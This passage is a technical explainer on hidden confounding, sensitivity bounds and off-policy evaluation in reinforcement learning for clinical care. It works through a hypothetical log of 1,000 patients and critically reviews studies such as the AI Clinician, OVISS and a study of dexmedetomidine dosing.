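Increasing the sample from 1,000 patients to 100,000 shrinks the usual 95% margin of error on the 63.5% from about 4 percentage points to about 0.4, but the true figure is 14 points away.

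Statisticians call a quantity identified if every explanation that fits both the data and the assumptions gives it the same value. Survival under treatment isn't identified here, because the second hospital in the earlier example had the same log but a harmful treatment. Juliani, Li and Bareinboim (2026), in *Confounding Robust Continuous Control via Automatic Reward Shaping*, note that under hidden confounding an agent generally can't recover action values from a log "regardless of the sample size". Namkoong, Keramati and colleagues (2019), in *Off-policy Policy Evaluation For Sequential Decisions Under Unobserved Confounding*, point out that the standard corrections, modelling the outcomes and reweighting the logged cases, can't remove the effect of a factor nobody recorded.

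### What the log establishes without assumptions

The log still limits the possible survival rates, as one loan officer's record limited the possible default rate. If the hospital had treated everyone, the 317.5 treated survivors would still have survived, and so would anywhere from none to all of the 500 untreated patients. Survival under treatment is therefore between 31.75% and 81.75%, and by the same reasoning survival without treatment is between 42.5% and 92.5%. The width of each range is the share of patients who got the other action.

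Both true values lie inside their ranges, but the ranges overlap so much that treatment might lower survival by up to 60.75 percentage points or raise it by up to 39.25. With two actions and a yes-or-no outcome, the range for the difference is always exactly 100 points wide and includes zero. So bounds of this kind, which Namkoong and colleagues trace to the economist Charles Manski, can never prove that one of the two actions is better.

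### Limiting how much the hidden factor matters

An analyst has to assume something about the hidden factors to get a more useful answer. The marginal sensitivity model assumes that, among patients with the same record, hidden factors multiply or divide the odds of treatment by at most L. There is no hidden confounding if L is 1, and the model gives the same ranges as above if L is unlimited.

The clinicians in the example treated half the patients, so the overall odds were 1 to 1. They treated 90% of severe cases, at odds of 9 to 1, and 10% of mild cases, at odds of 1 to 9. The true L is therefore 9. An analyst who doesn't know this can still work out what each value of L would imply:

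1. If the odds of treatment for every kind of patient lie between 1/L and L, no kind is more than L times as common in one group as in the other. "Kind" here can include how the patient would fare with and without treatment.
2. Of the treated patients, 36.5% died. Patients who would die under treatment must therefore make up at least 36.5%/L of the untreated group.
3. If everyone had received treatment, the death rate would have been at least the average of these two figures, (0.365 + 0.365/L)/2. Survival is then at most (1.635 − 0.365/L)/2.
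4. Of the untreated patients, 15% died. Patients who would die without treatment can therefore make up at most 15% × L of the treated group.
5. If nobody had received treatment, the death rate would have been at most (0.15 + 0.15L)/2. Survival is then at least 1 − 0.075(1 + L).

Withholding treatment is certainly better as long as the figure in step 5 exceeds the one in step 3. The two figures are equal, at 74.25% survival, when L = 0.365/0.15, or about 2.4, the ratio of the two death rates in the log.

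The formula in step 5 works for L up to about 5.7. Above that, it would make survivors rarer among the treated than the model allows, and the minimum becomes 0.425(1 + 1/L). The table gives the full ranges, with the other two limits calculated the same way.

| L | Survival if all are treated | Survival if none are | Better according to the bounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 63.5% | 85% | Withholding |
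| 1.5 | 54.4–69.6% | 81.3–87.5% | Withholding |
| 2 | 47.6–72.6% | 77.5–88.8% | Withholding |
| 4 | 39.7–77.2% | 62.5–90.6% | Unclear |
| 9 (true value) | 35.3–79.7% | 47.2–91.7% | Unclear |
| No limit | 31.75–81.75% | 42.5–92.5% | Unclear |

An analyst who assumes that L is at most 2 will falsely conclude, with a mathematical guarantee, that withholding treatment is better. The analyst can't detect the mistake from the log, because the log fits every value of L in the table equally well.

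The limit therefore has to come from somewhere else. Namkoong and colleagues suggest consulting the people who made the decisions and reporting the design sensitivity, which is the amount of confounding at which the conclusion would change. Here the design sensitivity is an L of 2.4, meaning that hidden factors could raise a 50% chance of treatment to at most 71% or lower it to at least 29%. A clinician who knows that staff treat nearly all the worst-looking patients and few of the others could say at once that this range is too narrow.

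Strong effects are harder to explain away. If 45% of treated patients and 5% of untreated patients had died, L would have to exceed 9 to overturn the conclusion.

### One confounded decision or many

Doctors make many decisions about each intensive care patient, and a hidden factor can influence all of them. Namkoong and colleagues limit this influence with a number Γ, which compares two hidden conditions directly instead of comparing each with the average. In the example, the odds of treatment are 81 times as high for severe patients as for mild ones, so the true Γ is 81. The log's ranking can be trusted only if Γ is at most about 3.3.

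They use a simple example to show how quickly the problem grows. A patient is equally likely to be lucky or unlucky. Only lucky patients recover, whatever the doctor does. At each step, the doctor treats lucky patients with probability 52.4% and unlucky patients with probability 47.6%, which corresponds to a Γ of 1.21. In the log, a patient treated at every one of T steps is therefore 1.1ᵀ times as likely to be lucky as unlucky. The AI Clinician's 72 hours contain 18 four-hour steps, over which this ratio reaches 5.6. In the log, 85% of patients who were always treated recover, compared with 15% of those who were never treated, although treatment has no effect.

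If the chances are two in three and one in three (Γ = 4), always treating appears to cure 67% after one step, 97% after five and 99.9% after ten. A valid worst-case range must allow for such errors at every step, so it soon covers almost every possible outcome.

The problem is much smaller if a hidden factor influences only one decision. Namkoong and colleagues argue that this is realistic when an expert makes the first decision using unrecorded information and staff then follow a protocol based on recorded measurements. In their example, the first decision is whether to give a sepsis patient antibiotics on arrival.

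Their method keeps the observed outcomes of patients who got the action in question and makes a pessimistic estimate for those who didn't. It makes this estimate by fitting a prediction that gives outcomes below the prediction Γ times the weight of those above it. Among the 1,000 patients, 63.5% of those treated survived. With Γ = 2, the method estimates that 46.5% of the untreated patients would have survived if treated. Survival if everyone gets treatment is then at least the average of the two, 55%. When there are later decisions, the method first reweights the logged outcomes to match what the new policy would do at those steps.

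They tested it on a sepsis simulator with up to five steps. The simulated staff gave antibiotics at the start more often to patients who were going to do well anyway, so an ordinary estimate exaggerated the benefit of antibiotics. The true Γ was 5, and the new bounds still showed that giving antibiotics immediately was better for any assumed Γ up to 5.6. A cruder bound, which multiplies or divides each outcome's weight by Γ, showed this only up to 1.75.

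In a second test, simulated children with autism either used a speech device throughout or began with a therapist and added the device after 12 weeks if progress was slow. Clinicians used unrecorded impressions to decide who got the device at week 12. When starting with the therapist was the worse policy, the ordinary estimate still favoured it, but the new bounds showed that modest confounding could explain the apparent advantage. When it was the better policy, the bounds confirmed its advantage up to a Γ of 4.2.

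These results depend on knowing which decision was confounded. In a real intensive-care unit, the doctor's impression of the patient probably affects the fluid dose at noon as well as the antibiotics on arrival. Namkoong and colleagues did not resolve the case of a few confounded decisions because the calculation becomes much harder. They also found that estimates were unreliable beyond ten steps because too few logged patients had followed the policy being evaluated.

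### Q-learning for the worst case

Li, Zhang and Bareinboim (2025), in *Confounding Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning*, deal with confounding at every step without setting any limit on its strength. Their method, Causal-DQN, is a version of the deep Q-network (DQN), which does Q-learning with a neural network. It learns a lower bound on each action's value:

Q(x, a) = P(a | x) × average of [r + γ × max over a′ of Q(x′, a′)] + (1 − P(a | x)) × [lowest reward + γ × lowest value of any situation]

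The first part is the usual Q-learning target, averaged over the entries in which the demonstrator took action a. The second part covers the entries in which the demonstrator chose something else. The log doesn't show what a would have led to in those cases, so the method assumes the lowest possible reward, followed by the worst possible situation. For a single decision, this gives the lower limits from the 1,000 patients: 0.5 × 63.5% = 31.75% with treatment and 0.5 × 85% = 42.5% without.

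In practice, the method uses every log entry to update the values of all the actions. The action the demonstrator took gets the usual target, and all the others get the worst-case target. The method estimates the worst situation by sampling some situations at random and taking the lowest value among them.

Li, Zhang and Bareinboim tested this on twelve Atari games by covering part of the screen that the demonstrator could see. In Pong, they hid the opponent's paddle and the score. The demonstrator hit the ball to the centre only when the opponent was stuck in a corner, so centre shots looked better in the data than they were. Causal-DQN learned to aim for the corners, where the opponent couldn't return the ball. Scores for five of the games are below.

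| Game | Demonstrator, full screen | Ordinary DQN, same data source | Causal-DQN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | 20.8 | −20.8 | 21.0 |
| Boxing | 89.0 | −9.8 | 71.5 |
| Breakout | 219.2 | 1.2 | 131.2 |
| Gopher | 5,480.6 | 752.0 | 7,327.2 |
| Seaquest | 1,412.4 | 281.6 | 980.0 |

Causal-DQN averaged 1.04 across the twelve games and the ordinary DQN averaged 0.10, on a scale where 0 is random play and 1 is the demonstrator's performance. Causal-DQN beat the demonstrator in seven games, perhaps because the demonstrator relied on irrelevant details that the mask removed.

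The improvement is large, but it is hard to know how much comes from handling confounding. Because the bound multiplies an action's apparent value by how often the demonstrator took it, the agent tends to follow the demonstrator, and these demonstrators were good. The comparison didn't include a behavioural clone, which would have shown how much simple copying achieves. The ordinary agents also had only a million steps to learn, while an ordinary agent that played the masked games itself usually started to improve after three million.

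The method also collected new data during training instead of relying on a fixed log. It queried the demonstrator for new actions and sometimes took a random action instead. Random actions have no hidden reasons behind them, so they serve as small experiments that a hospital log wouldn't contain.

The theory also assumes that the environment draws the hidden factor afresh at every step. But an opponent's position in Pong carries over from one frame to the next, as a patient's unrecorded illness does from one dose to the next. The agent still did well in Pong, although the theory's guarantee does not apply there.

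With a stronger demonstrator, Causal-DQN's average fell to 0.55 on the corresponding scale, although its raw scores rose in most games. It failed at Boxing because the new demonstrator fought in the half of the ring that the mask covered. When the researchers masked the other half, Causal-DQN reached the top score of 100.

The bound is most informative when the recorded situation nearly determines what the demonstrator does. Suppose a task has 18 steps, success at the end is worth 1, and the worst situation is worth 0. If the demonstrator takes the action in question 99% of the time at each step, and always succeeds after doing so, the guaranteed value is 0.99¹⁸, or about 0.83. If the demonstrator takes it 90% of the time, the guaranteed value is about 0.15, and at 50% it is about 1/262,000.

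### Two successors from 2026

Multiplying by P(a | x) doesn't work for continuous actions, since the chance of any exact steering angle is zero. Li, Zhang and Bareinboim (2026), in *Causal Flow Q-Learning for Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning*, instead train a second network to estimate how closely an action resembles the demonstrator's. If the resemblance is strong, the agent uses the average of several value estimates. Otherwise, it gives more weight to the lowest one.

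The test used a fixed log from 25 simulated robot tasks. The demonstrators knew the exact positions of all the objects, but the learner saw only blurry images in which the robot arm sometimes blocked the view. The adjustment raised the average success rate from about 29% to about 35%. Most of the gain came from single-cube tasks, where success rose from 65% to 81%, but an older method already reached 82% there. The method uses the lowest of a few estimates, which isn't a true worst case, so the theoretical guarantee doesn't apply to the agent.

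Juliani and colleagues use the opposite bound. They assume the best about whatever the log doesn't show, which gives an upper limit V(x) on the value of each situation. An agent then practises in the simulator and gets an extra reward of γV(x′) − V(x) for moving from x to x′. This encourages it to explore promising situations. A misleading log may slow its learning, but the extra reward doesn't change which policy is best.

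The researchers hid one or more sensors from simulated robots in 18 settings. With the extra reward, an agent's median score was 1.09 times that of an agent without it. When the values came from CQL, which ignores hidden confounding, the median was 0.85 times. For a one-legged robot that couldn't sense its thigh angle, the best score rose from 1,450 to 2,762. Hiding four of its angles made the task impossible for every method.

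An agent with a memory but no log had a lower median (0.89) but a much higher mean (1.93, compared with 1.29), because it did extremely well in a few settings. In a test with a running robot that couldn't sense its body's angle, this agent scored 7,957 and the log-based method scored 2,055. When an agent can infer the hidden fact from the history, doing so can work far better than bounding the fact's effect.

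### Using traces of the hidden factor

A log that omits a hidden factor may still contain a proxy for it, which is a recorded variable that depends on that factor, such as a nurse's score for how ill a patient looks. Simply comparing patients who have the same score removes only part of the error.

Suppose a nurse gives a high score to 80% of the severe patients in the example and 20% of the mild ones. Comparing treated and untreated patients with the same score, then averaging over the scores, gives 65.9% survival with treatment and 81.6% without. The error is smaller than before, but treatment still looks harmful because clinicians treated severe patients more often than mild patients with the same score.

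A second proxy can remove the rest of the error. Suppose a triage desk also scored the patients on arrival, with the same error rates, and made mistakes unrelated to the nurse's. The treated patients then divide as follows.

| Triage score | Treated patients | High nurse's score | Low nurse's score | Survivors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 370 | 290 | 80 | 225.5 |
| Low | 130 | 80 | 50 | 92 |

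The analyst looks for two numbers, h₁ for a high nurse's score and h₂ for a low one, that reproduce the survivors in both rows:

290h₁ + 80h₂ = 225.5

80h₁ + 50h₂ = 92

The solution is h₁ = 0.483 and h₂ = 1.067. Averaging these values over all 1,000 patients corrects for the nurse's mistakes, though the values aren't survival rates themselves, and one of them is above 1. Half of the patients have a high score, so survival under treatment is (0.483 + 1.067)/2, or 77.5%, which is exactly right. The same calculation for the untreated patients gives 65%. The rule that assigns h₁ and h₂ to the scores is called a bridge function.

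This approach replaces the assumption of no hidden confounding with assumptions about the scores. The triage score must have no effect on survival except through the treatment. The nurse's score must not depend on the treatment or the triage score, once we know how ill the patient is. Both scores must also vary enough with the hidden factor, so two scores with only two levels each can't generally stand in for a hidden factor with five. Li, Zhang and Bareinboim list the existence of a bridge function as one of the critical assumptions behind such methods, and their own method avoids it by giving only bounds.

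As with the instruments discussed earlier, the data generally can't confirm these assumptions. Suppose the nurse copied the triage score half the time, which somebody would have to ask the nurse to find out. The equations would still have a solution, and all its numbers would be between 0 and 1, so it would look more sensible than the correct one. But it would give 67.5% survival with treatment and 79.2% without, so an agent would again withhold the treatment.

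### Are worst-case methods too timid?

Some evidence suggests that methods that guard against hidden causes are too cautious. When Namkoong and colleagues removed hidden confounding from the autism simulation, the crude bound could confirm that the better policy was better only up to a Γ of 1.32. In the robot tasks, taking the lowest of more value estimates generally made the agent worse, probably because it became too pessimistic. A hospital also can't avoid choosing when the ranges for two options overlap, since withholding treatment is itself one of the options.

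Part of this caution comes from loose bounds, which researchers can tighten. On the same autism data, the tighter bound held up to a Γ of 2.78. The rest of the caution comes from information missing from the log, so narrowing the range further would require another assumption.

A more serious objection is that planning for the worst case can lead to the wrong action. For the 1,000 patients, the guaranteed minimum survival rate is 42.5% without treatment and 31.75% with it. An agent that maximises this minimum therefore treats nobody, like one that averages the logged outcomes. 65% of the patients then survive, which is above the guaranteed minimum, but 92.5 more die than under the clinicians.

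The better comparison is with current practice. The log gives the clinicians' survival rate, 74.25%, without any assumption about hidden factors, provided that the outcomes are accurate and future patients are similar. A hospital could let an agent change the treatment only if the bounds prove that the change would improve this rate. At L = 9, neither treating everyone nor treating nobody meets this test, so the clinicians carry on as before. The hospital gives up the 32.5 extra survivors it would have gained by treating everyone, but avoids the 92.5 extra deaths from treating nobody.

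This rule can fail too. If the analyst assumes L = 2, treating nobody appears to guarantee at least 77.5% survival, and the hospital makes the harmful change. The rule also requires the clinicians to keep making the decisions. A clone can't replace them as the safe option, because only 71.25% of patients would survive under it.

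## Judging a new policy from old decisions

The log shows how patients fared under the clinicians who treated them. Before a hospital lets an agent make any treatment decisions, it needs to know how similar patients would fare under the agent. Estimating this from old records is called off-policy evaluation. The usual methods assume overlap and no hidden confounding, but they can fail even when both assumptions hold, because few patients in the log may have received treatment similar to what the agent recommends.

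### Reweighting the patients who match

Importance sampling, which corrected for uneven police patrols earlier, keeps the patients whose treatment agreed with the new policy and lets each one stand in for similar patients whose treatment didn't:

1. Estimate the behaviour policy b(a | x) from how often clinicians took each action in each situation.
2. At every step of a patient's record, divide the probability that the new policy π would take the logged action by the probability that clinicians would.
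3. Multiply these ratios together to get the patient's weight.
4. Multiply each patient's total reward by that weight, and average over all the patients in the log.

If the new policy always takes the same action in a given situation, a patient's weight falls to zero at the first disagreement.

Suppose the log of 1,000 patients includes severity, and the new policy is to treat everyone. Clinicians treated 90% of severe patients, so each treated one gets a weight of 1/0.9, and the 270 survivors among them count as 300. Clinicians treated only 10% of mild patients, so each treated one gets a weight of 10, and the survivors among them, 47.5 on average, count as 475. The estimated survival rate is therefore 775 in 1,000, or 77.5%, which is correct. Without the severity column, the estimate would still be 63.5%.

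A few patients with huge weights can dominate the average. Weighted importance sampling divides by the sum of the weights instead of the number of patients, which makes the estimate much less erratic but introduces some bias.

The effective sample size shows how much information remains after reweighting. A common formula is

effective sample size = (sum of weights)² / (sum of squared weights)

If all the weights are equal, the effective sample size is the number of patients. In the example, 500 patients received treatment, but the effective sample size is 180 because the 50 mild cases have half of the total weight.

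### Eighteen decisions in a row

The loss is tolerable when each patient has only one decision. But the AI Clinician's 72-hour window contains up to 18, and a patient's recorded treatment has to match the new policy at every decision for that patient to count fully. The table assumes that clinicians take the new policy's action with the same probability at each step, independently of the other steps. It uses a log of 80,000 patients, about the size of the AI Clinician's larger database.

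| Agreement at each step | Chance of matching at all 18 | Expected matches in 80,000 | Weight of each match |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 4 in 10 billion | 0.00003 | 2.6 billion |
| 50% | 4 in a million | 0.3 | 262,144 |
| 80% | 1.8% | 1,441 | 56 |
| 95% | 40% | 31,777 | 2.5 |

In the top row, the estimate will almost certainly be zero. If one patient happened to match and survived, ordinary importance sampling would estimate a survival rate of about 3.2 million percent. Weighted importance sampling would give 100%, which looks more reasonable but is still based on one patient.

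Researchers often soften the new policy so that no weight is exactly zero. The AI Clinician's designers gave the recommended action a probability of 99% and shared the remaining 1% among the other 24. If the split is equal, a patient whose treatment differed from the recommendation once still counts about 2,400 times less than an otherwise similar patient whose treatment always matched it, so softening doesn't add much information.

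### Predicting the outcome instead

Riachi, Mamdani and colleagues (2021), in *Challenges for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare*, describe an alternative family of direct methods, which model the new policy's value instead of reweighting patients. A popular one is fitted Q-evaluation:

1. Start with an action value Q(x, a) of zero everywhere.
2. For each log entry, calculate r + γ × Q(x′, a′), where a′ is the action the new policy would take in the next situation x′.
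3. Train a model to predict these numbers from x and a.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the values settle. Then average Q over the patients' first situations, using the new policy's first action in each.

This method uses every patient, so its estimates vary much less from sample to sample. But when clinicians rarely took a′ in situations like x′, the model extrapolates its value from other cases, which can cause the overestimates described earlier. A narrow confidence interval is weak evidence against this error, because its width usually reflects the number of patients and not the quality of the extrapolation.

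Doubly robust methods combine the two approaches by starting with the model's prediction and using importance weights to correct its errors. Suppose a model predicts a 70% survival rate with treatment for both severe and mild patients. In the records, 45 fewer treated severe patients survive than predicted, which counts as 50 fewer after weighting, and 12.5 more treated mild patients survive than predicted, which counts as 125 more. The net correction is 75 more survivors per 1,000 patients, which raises the estimate from 70% to the correct 77.5%. Over many steps, though, the correction depends on the same unstable weights.

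### The AI Clinician's claimed gains

The AI Clinician's designers built it from 17,083 intensive-care admissions in Boston and tested it on 79,073 from other American hospitals. In each of its 750 states, it chose among 25 combinations of fluid and vasopressor, with five levels of each. Survival scored +100 and death −100. The designers trained 500 versions on different groupings of the data, then used weighted importance sampling to pick the one with the best lower confidence limit.

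*The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* reports that, in the larger database, the AI Clinician's policy had an estimated value of 84.5, compared with 56.9 for the clinicians' policy. The system recommended less fluid on average than clinicians gave, and it recommended vasopressors 30% of the time, up from 17%. The paper also reports that mortality was lowest among patients whose actual doses matched the recommended ones.

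Translating these values into deaths makes the claimed gain look less plausible. Rewards lost 1% of their value at each step, and records in the Boston data averaged about 14 steps. On that basis, the clinicians' 56.9 corresponds to a mortality of about 17%, close to the 16.4% who died in hospital. The AI Clinician's 84.5 corresponds to between 1% and 2%. Better doses of fluid and vasopressors would have to prevent about nine in ten of these deaths, which is hard to believe.

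The result also depended on how the designers estimated the clinicians' behaviour. When they kept the same AI policy but estimated that behaviour in 500 different ways, the AI's lower confidence limit exceeded the clinicians' upper limit only 66.4% of the time.

### A dispute over one patient and a policy of doing nothing

Jeter, Josef and colleagues (2019), in *Does the "Artificial Intelligence Clinician" learn optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, tried to reproduce the system. They used the records of 5,366 Boston patients who had received both fluids and vasopressors, divided into one-hour steps. Their version also seemed to beat the clinicians, with a value equivalent to 30% mortality instead of 40%. But it recommended no treatment for one patient during a 15-hour period, although the patient's blood pressure was below the usual target for much of that time.

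Jeter and colleagues also noted that in most of the 500 versions in the original paper, a policy of giving no drugs to anyone had a higher estimated value than the clinicians' policy. They argued that importance sampling does not penalize an agent for difficult cases, because patients who received intensive treatment and died drop out of the estimate if the agent would have treated them differently.

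Komorowski and colleagues replied that Jeter's team had built a different model for a different group of patients, and that a single "cherry-picked" patient proves nothing about the AI Clinician. The patient's own clinicians had also tolerated very low blood pressure for more than ten hours with little or no increase in vasopressors, which suggests that something important was missing from the record. They added that raising blood pressure in the short term doesn't always improve survival, so they had rewarded only survival.

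They were probably right about the patient, but their answer about the no-drug policy is less reassuring. They explained that its estimate uses only patients who received no drugs, and those patients are the healthiest. They argued that the AI Clinician can't have benefited in the same way because it recommends more vasopressors than clinicians gave. This shows that the AI Clinician's estimate doesn't come only from untreated patients, but someone would have to examine the weights to find out which patients it does come from.

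Jeter and colleagues' argument also needs a qualification, because importance sampling is supposed to compensate for the difficult cases that drop out by giving more weight to equally difficult ones that match. This fails when no equally difficult cases match, or when the recorded state doesn't distinguish difficult cases from easier ones.

Komorowski and colleagues also checked their model by simulating patients under the clinicians' policy. The model predicted 22.47% mortality, compared with 22.5% in the data. This is a useful test of the software, but the data contain many examples of what clinicians did, so the model could pass and still be badly wrong about a policy they seldom followed.

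### Twenty-five patients out of 3,855

*Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings* (Omer Gottesman and others, 2018) had already examined the weights for a similar system. Three of the AI Clinician's designers were among its authors. The team trained a policy on Boston sepsis patients and tested it on 3,855 others. On average, only 25 of them had a non-zero weight. The records of patients with non-zero weights averaged 3.7 four-hour steps, compared with 13 for all patients, so the evaluation of a treatment for severe illness relied on a few patients with unusually short stays.

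The team also evaluated a policy that always took the clinicians' most common action in each state. Even though this policy stayed close to the clinicians' decisions, only 167 patients had treatment that matched it throughout, and their records averaged six steps.

The estimators gave incompatible results. Unweighted importance sampling produced values many orders of magnitude outside the possible range of −100 to 100. A model of how patients change produced stable values of around 70, but with the team's discounting, even a policy under which nobody died would score only about 50 for stays of average length. The learned policy appeared better than the clinicians' under a weighted doubly robust method. That advantage disappeared with a weighted method that didn't use the model, and giving no treatment then looked best.

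The recommendations were unstable too. The team grouped patients into 100 states and trained a policy, then repeated the process with different random starting points for the grouping. The new policies recommended the same treatment as the original only 26% of the time. With 200 states, agreement fell to 14%. An evaluation of one policy is therefore weak evidence about the next one that the same program would produce from the same data.

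Some of the recommendations were also clinically implausible. The agent tended to recommend minimal treatment for the sickest patients. Nearly all of them had received aggressive treatment, and many had died, so the log contained bad results from treating them but almost none from leaving them untreated.

Gottesman and colleagues recommend always inspecting the weights and evaluating policies that stay close to clinicians' practice. They also suggest that a policy could offer clinicians several reasonable treatments instead of one, which would let more patients count towards the estimate.

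### Why patients who match the advice do better

The AI Clinician's other evidence is that mortality was low among patients treated as it advised, but a harmful policy can produce the same result. In the example of 1,000 patients, an agent that recommends treating nobody would pass this test, because the untreated patients were mostly mild cases and survived more often than the others.

Gottesman and colleagues found this effect in the real data. They plotted mortality against the difference between the dose each patient received and the dose their agent recommended. The graph was U-shaped, with the lowest mortality where the two doses were equal, as if the agent had found the ideal dose. But the graphs for a policy that picked doses at random and for one that never gave any drugs were also U-shaped, and for vasopressors all three curves were indistinguishable.

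The way researchers group doses helps explain this. Most patients who get a drug get a small dose, while a few get very large ones. If researchers split the non-zero doses into four equally common levels, the typical dose in each of the lower three is close to zero compared with the largest doses. For most patients, the difference on the graph is therefore nearly the same as the dose they received, whatever the policy recommended. Sicker patients receive larger doses and die more often, so mortality rises with the difference.

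The AI Clinician used the same kind of grouping. Its graphs also averaged the dose difference over each patient's stay. As Komorowski and colleagues acknowledged, a patient who received a litre more than recommended and later a litre less would count as having received exactly the recommended dose. Their reply included new graphs that added up the differences so that they couldn't cancel out, but these still compare patients who may not have been equally ill.

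### An effective sample of three

Later studies have often reported the effective sample size, though this hasn't always changed the conclusion. Lee, Chung and colleagues (2024), in *Reinforcement learning model for optimizing dexmedetomidine dosing to prevent delirium*, trained an agent on 2,531 intensive-care admissions in Seoul. Dexmedetomidine is a sedative, and delirium is acute confusion, common in intensive care. The agent chose a dose every six hours, and admissions averaged 17 steps. It received a reward of 1 if the patient finished the stay without delirium and a penalty of 1 at any step with delirium.

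The table gives the estimated values, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets.

| Policy | Fitted Q-evaluation | Weighted importance sampling |
|---|---|---|
| Clinicians | −0.051 (−0.077 to −0.025) | 0.283 (0.249 to 0.313) |
| Agent | 0.390 (0.361 to 0.420) | −0.475 (−3.197 to 1.222) |

The abstract includes only the results in the first column, where the agent is clearly better. In the second column, the agent's estimate is worse than the clinicians', and its interval is so wide that it extends above 1, the highest possible total reward. The effective sample size was 3.33 of the 2,531 admissions, and 8 of 274 at a second hospital, in Salzburg. Lee and colleagues concede that these samples are too small to evaluate the policy with reasonable certainty.

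The clinicians' row shows that the narrow intervals in the first column don't guarantee accurate estimates. Clinicians produced the log, so when importance sampling evaluates their own policy, every weight is 1 and the estimate is the average of the recorded outcomes, 0.283. Fitted Q-evaluation should give roughly the same answer, but it was off by 0.33, and its interval doesn't come close to including that average. Across five test sets, its estimates for the clinicians ranged from −0.570 to 0.436, while the importance sampling estimates stayed between 0.270 and 0.292. Errors of this size make the agent's apparent advantage of 0.44 hard to trust.

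The agent's doses are another reason for caution. It recommended about half as much dexmedetomidine as clinicians gave. Clinicians gave more to patients who developed delirium (an average of 0.236 micrograms per kilogram per hour) than to those who did not (0.153). Lower doses may be better, but if clinicians gave more of the sedative to patients who were already becoming agitated, the drug would look harmful in the log even if it helped.

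### The vasopressin study

The strongest recent study of this kind is OVISS, which Kalimouttou, Kennedy and colleagues (2025) describe in *Optimal Vasopressin Initiation in Septic Shock*. Septic shock is sepsis with dangerously low blood pressure, and doctors usually treat it first with norepinephrine. The researchers studied when doctors should add a second drug, vasopressin, using data on 14,453 patients at 232 hospitals. They trained an agent on 3,608 patients in California and tested it mainly on 10,217 patients from three other databases.

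Each hour, the agent decided only whether to start vasopressin. That policy is much easier to evaluate than one that picks among 25 actions every four hours. The agent would have given vasopressin to 87% of the patients in the three other databases, whereas clinicians gave it to 31%. It also would have started the drug slightly earlier and while patients were on a lower dose of norepinephrine.

The agent's estimated advantage under weighted importance sampling was 31 points of reward, with a 95% interval of 15 to 52. For the 628 Californian patients held back for testing, the interval was −48 to 129. The main article doesn't report an effective sample size, so readers can't tell how many patients the comparison really depends on.

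The researchers also compared the hours in which treatment matched the agent's advice with those in which it didn't. To avoid the error in the U-shaped graphs, they weighted patients to account for differences in recorded condition and earlier treatment. Treatment that matched the advice was associated with lower odds of death in hospital (odds ratio 0.81, 95% interval 0.73 to 0.91).

They tested this result more thoroughly than most researchers do. For example, they checked whether matching the advice predicted if a death fell in an odd or even time block, which the advice couldn't affect, and found no statistically significant association. But the result was sensitive to modelling choices, and was no longer significant when they used two-hour steps or gave all parts of the reward equal weight. Adding hospital and unit characteristics in one database gave an odds ratio of 0.87, with an interval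 of 0.75 to 1.01.

Kalimouttou and colleagues also report an E-value, which measures how strong a hidden confounder would have to be to explain the whole result. When deaths are common, the usual method approximates the risk ratio R by the square root of the odds ratio, inverted here so that it exceeds 1:

R = √(1/0.81) = 1.11

E = R + √(R × (R − 1)) = 1.46

A hidden factor could therefore explain the result if it were linked to both matching the advice and surviving by a risk ratio of 1.46 each, over and above everything the researchers adjusted for. The same calculation for the upper end of the interval, 0.91, gives 1.27, so a weaker factor could make the result statistically insignificant. (The article describes a factor that increases both adherence to the rule and mortality, but such a factor would make the rule look worse than it is.)

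These thresholds are modest. Among the 1,000 patients, severe cases were nine times as likely to receive treatment as mild ones, and six times as likely to die without it. The OVISS records didn't include the source of the infection or how soon doctors brought it under control. A team that responds quickly might start vasopressin early and also control the infection early, and controlling the infection could be what saves the patient.

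Murray, Bauer and colleagues (2026), in *ABC'S of AI*, use OVISS to show clinicians how to appraise such studies. They praise its use of several outside databases, transparent reporting and range of sensitivity analyses. But they note that it lacked data on antibiotics, and that the agent received data on a patient's present condition but not on recent trends or earlier treatment. They doubt whether researchers can reliably identify septic shock in two of the databases. They also think the simple rules that the agent outperformed were poor comparisons. One rule took effect only when norepinephrine exceeded 0.7 micrograms per kilogram per minute, but 0.25 might have been a fairer threshold.

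Their most interesting criticism concerns the reward. The agent lost 20 points for a death and could gain 1 for each reduction in the norepinephrine dose, so many small reductions could outweigh a death. Trials have found that vasopressin lets doctors use less norepinephrine. The reward therefore favored starting vasopressin in nearly everyone, even if it had no effect on survival. However, the agent also had the higher score when Kalimouttou and colleagues evaluated the mortality part of the reward separately.

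Randomized trials of vasopressin and related drugs found a smaller benefit. Murray and colleagues cite a pooled risk ratio for death of 0.95, with an interval of 0.87 to 1.04. These trials mostly tested whether to give the drugs, not when to start them, so good timing could produce a larger benefit. Some subgroup analyses of an earlier trial suggest that vasopressin works better in less severe shock. OVISS makes a good case for a trial of earlier vasopressin, but the evidence isn't strong enough to justify giving it to 87% of patients.

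### Checking whether the weights work

If the weights are correct, patients who received different treatments should look alike after weighting, which epidemiologists call covariate balance. Of the 1,000 patients, 450 severe and 50 mild cases were treated, while 50 severe and 450 mild cases were not. The correct weights make each of these four groups count as 500 patients, so severe cases make up half of both the treated and the untreated. If an analyst wrongly assumed that clinicians treated half of the severe cases and half of the mild ones, all the weights would be 2. Severe cases would still make up 90% of the treated patients and 10% of the untreated, and this imbalance would reveal the mistake.

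Spear, Pope and Sebire (2026), in *Evaluating covariate balance for long time horizon Markov decision processes*, applied this check to the standard sepsis task, which has 18 steps and 25 actions. They trained models to predict clinicians' actions, used them to weight the patients, and compared groups that had received different sequences of treatment. Balance never met the usual standard. On test data, weighting improved balance for only the first two steps, then made the groups less alike. When fluids were the only treatment, reducing the actions to five, the improvement lasted four steps.

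The failure has two possible explanations, and Spear and colleagues can't say which is right. The models of clinicians' behaviour may be wrong, in which case the published evaluations are probably biased. Or the models may be adequate, but the weights may vary too much for the check to work over long periods. Some weights were so large that calculations with them produced numbers too big for the computer to store. Either way, nobody has shown that the weights in these studies work as intended.

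Spear and colleagues show that two standard ways of controlling the weights give the misleading impression that weighting improves balance at every step. Clipping, for example, limits every weight to some maximum, say 1,000. Suppose clinicians had a 50% chance of choosing one patient's treatment at each step and a 20% chance of choosing another's. After two steps, the weights are 4 and 25, so the second patient counts for more, as intended. After 18 steps, they are about 262,000 and 3.8 trillion, and clipping reduces both to 1,000. Once every weight is at the limit, all patients count equally, as they would without weighting.

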